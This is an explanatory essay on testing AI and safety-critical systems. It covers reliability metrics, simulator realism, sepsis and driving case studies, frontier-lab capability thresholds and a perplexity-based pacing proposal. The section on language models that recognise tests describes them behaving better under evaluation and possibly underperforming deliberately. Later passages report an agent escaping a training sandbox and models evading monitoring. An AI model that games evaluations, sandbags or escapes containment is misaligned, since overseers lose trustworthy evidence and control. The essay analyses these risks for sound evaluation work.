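The usual score for an agent is its average success rate over all attempts. A stricter measure, which researchers write as pass^k, is the probability that the agent succeeds on all of k attempts at the same task. If every attempt has a 90% chance of success, independently of the others, the probability of eight successes is

0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43, or 43%.

The probability of at least one success in eight attempts (pass@8) is more than 99.99%. The same agent can therefore look nearly perfect or quite unreliable depending on the measure, so a criterion has to specify which one it uses.

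The 43% figure applies if all tasks are equally hard for the agent. If it fails the same tenth of the tasks every time, its score for eight successes in a row is 90%. Real agents score between these two figures. Testers can estimate the score from repeated runs. If an agent succeeds in nine out of ten runs of a task, 84 of the 120 possible sets of three runs contain no failure, so the estimate for three successes in a row is 70%.

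*SEATauBench* (2026) divides the score for repeated success by the average score, which would give 0.48 for the agent with 43%. This ratio measures consistency and can't serve as a pass criterion by itself, because an agent that solved only one task in ten, but solved it every time, would get a perfect 1.

The choice of measure depends on the consequences of failure. If a programmer can ask for eight solutions and a reliable test picks out the one that works, a single success is enough. If an agent handles the same kind of refund for thousands of customers, it makes sense to require repeated success, because most customers will not get a second try and a wrong payment may be hard to reverse.

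Repeated runs also show whether failures are due to chance. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gives agents analytical work in several stages and sorts the tasks by whether the agent should go ahead, take a different route or stop. On tasks that called for a different route, 11 of 13 agents got no task right on all three attempts, and the best agent did so on 11% of them. Failures recurred from one attempt to the next, so trying again would not have helped much. On tasks where the agent should stop, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got the same share of tasks right on all three attempts as it did on at least one, so it either always succeeded or always failed on a given task.

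A simulation can misrepresent both the customers and the company. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) had real people play the customers in 165 τ-bench tasks and found that they behaved differently from the simulated ones. In *$\tau^\tau$-Bench* (2026), agents build a customer service agent for a simulated client, and every rule they need is either in the documents or known to the client. A real client may have forgotten to decide who can approve a large refund, and a good contractor would notice and ask.

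## Whether a pass in testing predicts performance in use

The buyer of an AI agent wants to know how it will treat real customers. Completing every task in a simulated shop is evidence of that only if the simulation resembles a real shop in the ways that affect the agent's performance.

A confidence interval accounts only for chance in which cases were sampled, so it does not cover differences between the test and actual use. If a system that checks photographs of moles catches 90% of the melanomas in a large test and the clinics later buy phones with a different camera, its sensitivity there could be 80%, even though the test result was accurate for the photographs used.

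A result can fail to carry over for four reasons:

- The people or inputs differ from those in the test, as when IDx-DR's sensitivity fell from 97% on laboratory pictures to 87% in its trial.
- Users respond to the output in ways that the test left out.
- A simulator departs from reality.
- The system behaves differently when somebody is testing it.

How people use a system can make a large difference to results, even when its test score stays the same. Suppose general practitioners refer 80% of melanomas without help, and the mole system flags 85% of all melanomas, including 85% of those the practitioners would miss. If they refer every mole that either they or the system find suspicious, they catch 97%. If they simply follow the system, they catch 85%. If they refer the moles they find suspicious but ignore nine in ten of the system's other flags, they catch about 82%.

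### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems supplies patient records software to American hospitals. In 2018 it released a model that warns staff which patients may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* explains that the researchers left out warnings that came after a clinician had intervened.

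Michigan researchers measured the Epic Sepsis Model's area under the curve (AUC), the chance that it gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without. Random guessing would score 0.5. Epic's fact sheet gave a range of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan result was 0.63. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, yet raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Only about one alert in eight was correct.

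Epic disputed the study, but both figures may be right. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis is correct on its own terms but objects to the company's definition of sepsis, which relied on billing codes. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so a high score could partly reflect that suspicion. A test that counted such scores as correct predictions would accurately measure something of little use to the doctor.

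Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, it learns from each hospital's own data and uses a clinical definition of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems.

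| AUC | Epic's figure | Michigan study, 2021 | Four health systems, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.65 to 0.84 |
| Version 2 | 0.83 to 0.86 | | 0.82 to 0.92 |

This time the developer's figure was a fair guide, though a hospital would still need to run its own test of the model. One health system needed a cut-off of 14 to catch 60% of sepsis cases and another needed 37, so a hospital that used another's cut-off could miss many cases or get too many alerts. The study also left out patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet, because the model cannot score them reliably. At the University of Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases, so catching 60% of the rest means warning staff about only 42% of all cases.

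The score also depends on what counts as one prediction. The AUC for version 2 was 0.82 to 0.92 when Wong and colleagues counted each hospital visit once, but 0.72 to 0.83 when they counted every prediction made during a visit. The per-visit figure suits a hospital that wants a list of patients to watch, while the per-prediction figure is more relevant to a nurse deciding whether to act on the latest alert.

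Users may have affected these results too. During the 2026 study, staff were already receiving alerts from version 2. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered both a culture and antibiotics, so an alert that prompted those orders could make a false alarm count as a correct prediction. Version 1 ran without showing its alerts to staff, so it could not have prompted any orders, which may explain part of the difference in results. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates had not changed from earlier years, so the effect was probably small.

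As of August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using version 1.

### How a simulator earns trust

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026) reviews 235 studies and describes two ways a simulator can mislead. A simulator that is easier than reality hides real failures and creates false confidence, while one that is harder raises false alarms, so engineers work on faults that exist only in the simulator.

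The engineers can begin by checking the code against cases with a known answer. A car that brakes from 30 mph at 7 metres per second squared must stop in v²/(2a), or 12.8 metres. If the simulated car needs 15 metres, the code contains a mistake.

A simulator can model the real world inaccurately even if its code is correct, so the engineers also need to run the same scenarios on a track. Suppose they stage 200 scenarios with soft dummies and repeat them in the simulator. The car fails 20 times in each, so the failure rates match, but only 14 scenarios produce a failure in both. The simulator missed six failures that happened on the track and produced six that didn't happen there.

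This matters when the simulator reports no failures. After 3,000 clean runs, the failure rate in the simulator is below 1 in 1,000. If the simulator reveals 14 of every 20 real failures, the corresponding limit for the road is about 1 in 700. That detection rate is based on only 20 failures, so the true rate could be as low as 46%, which would raise the limit to about 1 in 460. Both road limits assume that the simulator is as good at revealing failures on the road as on the track.

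Uncertainty in a simulator's inputs can also determine whether a system passes a test. In the earlier braking example, the automated car stopped in time for a pedestrian 20 metres away, with 45 centimetres to spare. If the real brakes slow the car at 6 metres per second squared instead of 7, it hits the pedestrian at about 10 mph. A developer who knows the braking force only to within 5% cannot say whether the car passes that scenario. The developer should run the scenario across the whole plausible range of braking force and count it as a pass only if the car stops every time.

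Finally, the developer should limit its claims to the conditions it has checked. If test results match performance in use on dry roads at up to 30 mph, that is no evidence that they will match in rain or on motorways.

Much of the research doesn't directly measure whether simulated and real tests give the same pass or fail result. Of the 235 studies, 76% try to reduce the gap between simulation and reality, mostly by making traffic scenes and sensor data more realistic. Only 61 report measures for more than one of sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle movement and safety outcomes, even though a simulator that shows rain realistically can still get tyre grip wrong.

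*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) measured the gap between simulated and real driving by comparing driving software in four settings: pure simulation; a real vehicle that received simulated sensor data; mixed reality, which adds virtual objects to what real sensors detect; and fully real driving. Using a real vehicle removed errors in how the simulator modelled steering and braking, but the simulated sensor data still lacked real noise and changes in light. The study found mixed reality to be a practical compromise between realism and scale. It used a small model car indoors, so its results may not apply to full-size cars.

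### The UN's credibility rules

The UN's new rules for driverless vehicles also cover simulation. On 24 June 2026, members including China, the European Union and the United States established a global technical regulation by consensus, according to *ADS* (2026), a record kept by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Countries still have to write it into their own law. A parallel text, UN Regulation No. 185, will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the member states object within six months of 30 July, according to a notice from the United Nations (2026), so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027.

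Manufacturers have to show that their simulations, track tests and road tests are all credible, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains. Foretellix, which sells testing tools, quotes a paragraph in its post *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* under which assessors check whether the three kinds of test together cover enough to support the safety case. Track tests in rain could then make up for a simulator that models rain badly. Assessors may also run confirmatory tests in simulation, but under a proposed explanation of the rules, they should stay within what the simulator can do.

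In its comments on the draft, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the car industry in the United States, objects that the section on simulation is both too prescriptive and too vague. It says the requirements extend to the qualifications of individual staff, yet provide no clear benchmark for "sufficient" validation. The first complaint is weaker, since an untrained engineer can get wrong answers from a good simulator. The second is fair, because a manufacturer could document every step without committing to how closely the simulator must match reality.

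The rules' vagueness is partly deliberate. Japan's representative told the UN forum that they rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in use than on strict pass/fail criteria. The quality of the review therefore matters more. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, warned that without independent assessment, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations".

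The guidance document that accompanies the rules may eventually help, but it was still a draft in November 2026. UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as the date for its possible adoption. Basic matters are also unsettled in work on simulation for other vehicle rules, where UNECE's *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026) lists uncertainties, safety margins and levels of credibility among the subjects that still need agreement.

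Until then, a manufacturer can set a pass criterion for the simulator itself before comparing its results with track tests. The limit should depend on how much error the decision can tolerate. In the braking example, a 3% error in stopping distance is 59 centimetres, more than the car had to spare.

### Forecasts and crash records for driverless cars

The best check on a test is to compare its forecast with what happens after release. For driverless cars, the closest thing to a public forecast is probably Scanlon and colleagues' study of reconstructed fatal crashes, in which Waymo's software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 84% for a model of an attentive driver.

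The later record looks similar. A peer-reviewed analysis estimated an 85% reduction in serious-injury crashes over Waymo's first 56.7 million driverless miles, and Waymo's count through June 2026 shows a 95% reduction. The newer count includes only about three such crashes, so the range that allows for chance is roughly 85% to 99%.

The agreement is encouraging, but the two figures measure different things. The reconstructions covered a small number of crashes that someone else had started. The road record also reflects crashes that never happened because no human was driving drunk, speeding or looking at a phone. That record could be excellent even if the simulator overstated the car's ability to avoid a collision, because the car seldom causes crashes itself.

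The crash record also cannot show that Waymo set its acceptance limit at the right level. To find out whether the test separates safe from unsafe software, researchers would need crash records for versions that failed it, and a responsible company does not put those versions on the road. The record does make it very unlikely that the car that passed the tests is more dangerous than human drivers on the streets where it operates.

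A developer could allow a much better comparison by publishing a forecast before release that states the type of crash, the roads and the expected rate. If it forecast 0.3 injury crashes per million miles, its fleet should have about six in the first 20 million miles. If the forecast were right, there would be only about a 2% chance of twelve or more, so that many would be a good reason to look for a fault in the simulator. Outsiders would also need to know the mileage, which is why Consumer Reports wants regulators to collect it along with the crash reports.

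Near misses could reveal a bad forecast sooner because they are more common than crashes. A European Commission presentation listed by GlobalAutoRegs reports a test of two warning signs on recordings that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 0.88, and time to collision with an AUC of 0.83. Simulations often use these measures too, so evidence that they are related to real crashes is useful. But recognising a crash in a recording is easier than predicting which of two fleets will have more crashes.

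### Language models that recognise tests

A system can also pass because the test changes its behaviour. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and pollute less during it. A language model can learn to do something similar without anyone intending it, if its training rewarded good behaviour in situations that looked like tests.

Studies from 2025 and 2026 found that leading models can often tell a test from ordinary use, and sometimes mention it in their written reasoning. They tended to behave better when they recognised a test. In some experiments, researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with recognising a test, and bad behaviour became more common. The size of the effect varied between models and tests.

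A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can affect a pass. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in 1 in 1,000 conversations that it takes for tests, and in 1 in 50 of the others. It recognises 90% of test conversations and mistakes 5% of real ones for tests. The failure rate in the test is then

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.0029, or 0.29%,

while the rate in use is

0.05 × 0.001 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019, or 1.9%.

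If the acceptance limit is 0.5%, the model passes the test, but in use it fails almost four times as often as the limit allows. A larger test would not reveal this, but more realistic conversations would help. If the model recognised only 30% of them as tests, the measured failure rate would be 1.4% and the model would not pass.

A pass shows that the model can behave acceptably, but it is weaker evidence that the model will do so when nothing suggests it is being tested. Failures can also mislead, because a model may respond to an obviously staged emergency as if it were fiction. Testers can reduce both problems by using requests from real users, with their permission, and by scoring a sample of conversations after release the same way they scored the test.

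### Silent trials and limited pilots

Kwong and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, ran a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants on new patients without showing clinicians its output. The model's AUC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in the silent trial, which is no better than chance. The team found that the infants' ages and the side of the blockage were distributed differently from the development data, and the image format had changed. After the team corrected for these differences, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent data.

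A silent trial can also expose mistakes in how developers chose their stored cases. *DEPLOYR*, which describes software for running such trials, gives the example of excluding patients based on facts that emerge only after the model makes its prediction. A developer might leave out everyone who went home within a day, but nobody knows at admission who those patients will be.

Another advantage of testing a chatbot on live requests is that they contain no signs of a test. But a user's second message depends on the reply to the first, so a silent trial can fairly judge only the chatbot's first reply in each conversation.

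Hiding the system's output from practitioners prevents its errors from harming patients, but also prevents its correct findings from helping them. Suppose the mole system runs silently on 10,000 patients, 20 of whom have melanoma. Practitioners refer 16 of the 20, and the system flags about three of the four they miss. Before the trial, the testers should decide who will review such cases and how soon to call the patients back. Acting on these flags during the trial means the output affects a few patients' care, but it would be indefensible to leave three people with untreated cancer to keep the data clean.

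Some hospitals can't run a silent trial of every model. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both sepsis models silently, but the hospitals depended on the models for care. There is also little agreement on how to run a silent trial. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of AI in clinical use, cites work that found no formal guidance for such trials in health care. A buyer who hears that a product has passed a silent trial should ask how long the trial lasted and who judged the cases.

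A silent trial doesn't show how staff will respond to the system's output, so the next step is a pilot in which they see it. For the mole system, a pilot with 2,000 patients would include only about four melanomas, far too few to measure sensitivity. But it would produce about 100 flags, enough to show roughly how often doctors act on them. The criterion for the pilot should therefore concern the doctors' response. It is harder to establish whether patients end up healthier, and *AI as an intervention* points to randomised trials as the strongest way to do so. A buyer with 20 clinics could get some of this evidence by choosing ten at random to start first and comparing them with the other ten.

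A pilot exposes real people to the system's mistakes, as Amsterdam's did when it ran live welfare applications through a model whose bias turned out to have reversed. Earlier tests can put an upper limit on the expected harm. If they have shown that a system fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 uses, and one failure in 50 injures somebody, a pilot of 5,000 uses should cause at most 0.1 injuries on average. Releasing the system for a million uses without a pilot could cause 20. These figures assume that the earlier test results hold in real use, which they may not, so the pilot also needs a rule for stopping early.

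Pedestrians cannot opt out of meeting a driverless car in the way that patients can usually refuse to take part in a pilot. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that road testing exposes other road users to the failures the tests are meant to find. A company can reduce that risk by starting with a few cars at low speeds and keeping a safety driver on board. But whenever the driver takes over, the company must again simulate what the car would have done.

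## Capability thresholds for the most advanced AI models

The buyer of the mole system wants it to be good at finding melanomas, and a pass is evidence that it is. Developers of the most advanced AI models also test for abilities they hope not to find, such as being able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. A rule for such an ability works the other way round from an acceptance limit:

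1. The developer names a dangerous ability before any of its models has it.
2. It decides which safeguards a model with that ability would need, such as filters that block dangerous requests and protection against theft of the model.
3. It tests new models for the ability.
4. If a model has the ability, or the developer cannot rule it out, the developer adds the safeguards or holds the model back.

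### Failing to find an ability and ruling it out

A weak test of the mole system, with few melanomas, hurts the developer because the wide confidence interval makes the system more likely to fail. But a weak test helps a developer who has to add safeguards only when testers find a dangerous ability, because careless testers are less likely to find one.

A model that succeeds at a dangerous task in 5% of attempts has a 36% chance of failing every attempt in a 20-attempt test. But someone who tried 100 times with that model would almost certainly succeed at least once.

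This calculation assumes that the tests showed the model's full capabilities. When Anthropic reviewed its first year of testing under its safety policy, it found that some tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or picking the best of several answers. The company thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models. But users keep finding better prompts after release, and a model that recognises a test could deliberately perform below its ability.

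A stricter rule requires the developer to show that the model lacks the ability. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company began in October 2024 to require an "affirmative case" that a model is far enough from each threshold. In the same revision it stopped relying on tests specified in advance, which left it free to decide later what evidence would count. It argued that such tests may miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand.

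### What the frameworks fix beforehand

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) use the same approach. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (July 2025) is also voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The table compares the lower biology threshold in each company's framework with the code's general rule for severe risks.

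| | What triggers safeguards | Also fixed beforehand | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds in making and using catastrophic weapons | The main safeguards, and a risk report every three to six months | Which tests count, and how much help is "significant" |
| OpenAI | Meaningful help for novices in making known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Safeguards must be in place before release | How much help is "meaningful", and whether the safeguards are sufficient |
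| Google DeepMind | Help for people with low to medium resources that adds to expected harm on a severe scale | A safety case before release | Which scenarios to assume, and whether the safety case is convincing |
| EU code | Risk tiers that each company defines for itself | At least one tier that the model has not reached, and a safety margin | Where the tiers lie, and how wide the margin is |

OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but none of the three companies quantifies how much a model must help someone cause harm to reach the threshold. Two honest teams could therefore look at the same results and disagree about whether a model has reached it. OpenAI does compare each model with the tools of 2021, and because that baseline is fixed, small increases from one model to the next cannot add up unnoticed.

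The EU code requires companies to define their tiers in measurable terms, usually as model capabilities, and to release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. There must always be a tier above the present model, but a company can still set that tier's threshold high to suit itself.

Thresholds defined by a number also require judgement. Anthropic set its threshold for AI research at a model that could fit two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Some readers took this to mean doubling the productivity of researchers. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve. That is harder, because researchers who write code twice as fast may still have to wait for their experiments to finish. Anthropic had already said in February that ruling out that a model had reached its earlier threshold for AI research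 required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it based this on what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The day before the announcement, the company had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible, and declaring a threshold met too early is safer than declaring it too late. But outsiders cannot properly check either judgement. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic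 in October 2026* (2026), on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

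Anthropic argues that the danger depends on what every developer does. It says that if one company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Withdrawing a promise openly before it comes due has some merit, since other people may otherwise rely on it.

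Many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, according to the AI writer Mowshowitz in his post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Some concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. Their best argument is that a promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company. Competition was foreseeable in 2023, and Anthropic concedes in its policy that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer pauses and careless ones overtake it, "has not yet arisen".

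The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that can dramatically accelerate research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong case that they have contained the risk, and it will then match their precautions before going ahead. The collective-action argument supports conditions like these, but in a close race with several secretive companies, Anthropic would rarely have the evidence that either condition requires, so the commitment may never apply.

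Under its October 2024 policy, Anthropic could already lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent measures. OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly lets it relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Companies can also pause without having promised to. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it. OpenAI said it did so "at a real competitive cost", which helps explain why companies are reluctant to commit to pausing in advance.

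### Ability as a proxy for risk

Ziosi and colleagues describe capability thresholds as using a model's abilities as a proxy for risk, in place of the likelihood and severity of harm. Aviation regulators, by contrast, directly limit how often a catastrophic failure may happen.

An example with invented numbers shows what the proxy leaves out. Suppose 100 people a year try to make a certain weapon and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, so the expected number of attacks is 0.1 a year. A model that tripled everyone's chances would raise this to 0.3. If safeguards kept the model's help from nine in ten of these people, the figure would be 0.12. A test of the model's ability can at best reveal the tripling. The number of people who try, the strength of the safeguards and the deaths per attack all have to be estimated from other evidence.

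Ziosi and colleagues point out that safeguards are hard to justify or calibrate when the threshold isn't tied to a specific way harm could happen. In the example, the safeguards leave 0.02 extra attacks a year, or one every 50 years. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many people an attack would kill, which is not part of the threshold. Some harms also don't show up in tests of ability, such as the risks to fundamental rights that Ziosi and colleagues mention. For example, a model of ordinary ability could help an agency refuse benefits unfairly.

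One argument for using capability as a proxy for risk is that developers can measure it before release. Nobody knows how many people would try to build a biological weapon, and a developer that wanted to release its model could pick a low number. A capability threshold at least doesn't depend on that guess. Ziosi and colleagues also describe proposals to add quantitative risk tiers and models of particular scenarios. Developers could sensibly use capability to decide when safeguards are needed and the scenarios to decide how strong they must be.

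### Question tests and a trial with novices

The cheapest way to test a model for dangerous biological knowledge is to ask it questions. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) presents 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. OpenAI's o3 model scored 44%, while expert virologists with internet access averaged 22% on questions matched to their specialities.

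A developer can run such a test on every new model in an afternoon. But a model that can answer a question about a failed experiment may still be unable to get a beginner to carry out the experiment correctly, because the beginner may not notice what went wrong, describe it badly, or have shaky hands.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a more direct method, in which novices simulate the key steps with or without access to a model, and testers compare their success rates. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a similar test in a real laboratory. The researchers registered their plan, then randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone, on harmless tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus.

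Of the novices with AI help, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it. The difference is not significant, but the result does not rule out that the models gave useful help. So few people finished that the 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from about 10 percentage points worse to about 7 points better, which is compatible with AI help doubling the completion rate. If the models had raised the rate from 5% to 10%, a trial of this size would have had less than a one-in-four chance of detecting the difference. An 80% chance would require about 430 novices in each group.

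The trial also found hints of a benefit. The group with AI help did better on four of the five individual tasks, and an analysis combining the tasks estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but weak evidence about whether they gave "significant" help, especially since no framework specifies how much help counts as significant.

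A developer that wanted to show that its model gives no dangerous help could borrow the non-inferiority margin from clinical trials. It might require the upper end of the interval to be below three percentage points. The trial would have failed that test. Even if the model gave no help at all, the developer would need about 830 novices in each group for an 80% chance of passing.

Few companies could run a trial like that for each release. Hong and colleagues tested novices in the summer of 2025 and published the results the following February, when newer models were already in use. The trial can also miss the risk from people more dangerous than its volunteers, such as a trained biologist with a year to spare.

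The two methods work best in sequence. A model that cannot answer basic questions probably cannot guide anyone through the work, so a low score is fairly good evidence that the ability is absent. A high score is much weaker evidence that the ability is present. Once models outscore experts, developers can no longer use the question test to rule out the ability, and they have to run a slower test or add the safeguards anyway. For most developers, adding the safeguards will be quicker.

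### How Anthropic judged its 2026 models

Anthropic has two biology thresholds. The lower one, in the table above, concerns weapons of known kinds. The higher one concerns models that could significantly help more capable groups, such as moderately funded teams with expert support, make new weapons that could cause harms "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19".

In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026), Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

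That doubt seems justified, because the higher threshold is much harder to test for. Hong and colleagues could give beginners harmless versions of known procedures, but nobody can responsibly ask an expert team to invent a new pathogen to find out whether a model speeds them up. Testers therefore have to infer the answer from smaller tasks and expert opinion. A model might help only slightly with each task and still allow a team to complete the whole sequence for the first time.

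Anthropic also revised the higher threshold in May 2026 "to better track the threat model of concern". Changing a threshold as models get closer to it is reasonable if the old wording described the wrong danger, but a company that wanted to avoid reaching the threshold would do the same. Anthropic publishes each version with the changes marked, so critics can at least see and dispute them.

### Perplexity as a common yardstick

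Capability thresholds cover only the abilities that somebody thought to name. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies should also agree on limits using a general measure called perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model reads text in small pieces called tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over n tokens

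log-perplexity = −(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ.

Researchers also call log-perplexity the loss, and lower values are better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of ln 2, or about 0.69, and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Companies measure log-perplexity after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text.

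*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues for using perplexity as a measure because most of a modern model's abilities draw on what it learned by predicting text. Pachocki also published OpenAI's own scores, even though this helps competitors. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates from 13 models that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

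Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.70. He does not know what they will be and warns that "we may not be testing for them today" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). This uncertainty is the best reason for a general measure, which can give a warning without anyone having to guess the danger. He proposes that companies stop at an agreed limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

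OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea on 30 November. They want limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, which would loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. They call perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ". As Constantin notes, they did not specify where the first limit should lie, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. Without these details, their proposal suggests a measure but does not yet set a criterion.

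Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomes the idea of shared measures, publishes Anthropic's own loss curve and calls loss an excellent research tool, but he sees three problems with using it as a limit. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), explains these problems and includes his figures.

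First, loss does not capture what a model learns in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and receives rewards. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on a general measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but is less capable, scoring 137 against 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

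Kaplan's second objection is that a company could change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. In an extreme example from Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, a model that never produced the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z because it would give the correct token a probability of zero. An auditor would notice that change but might miss a subtler one.

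The third objection is that companies restricted in pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to teach models to act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for this stage and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, a limit on loss could make the next generation of models more dangerous at the same level of capability.

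Comparing different companies' models by perplexity is also difficult. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models both give a word a probability of 1/16. If one treats the word as a single token, its loss is ln 16, or about 2.8. If the other splits it into two tokens with a probability of 1/4 each, its loss per token is ln 4, or about 1.4, although it predicted the word no better. Companies could make their scores comparable by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens and testing on the same text. OpenAI currently tests on its own code, which it presumably doesn't want to share with competitors, but Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared set of texts.

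Pachocki had acknowledged several of these weaknesses, including the difficulty of comparing companies and the advances that pretraining loss misses. OpenAI's own scores illustrate the second weakness. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that they barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, because nearly all of the progress came from training after pretraining.

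Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit on perplexity. They argue that a limit that misses some kinds of progress is incomplete but not harmful, and that a concrete number is harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case. They are more worried that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit held, then leap ahead when it was lifted or somebody broke it, so they would also limit research on those methods.

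Kaplan would track three other things alongside loss: how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These relate more directly to the danger but are harder to measure. Anthropic had difficulty deciding whether it had met its threshold for AI research, which suggests that companies could argue about the third measure for months. A loss score is quick to calculate and leaves less to interpret.

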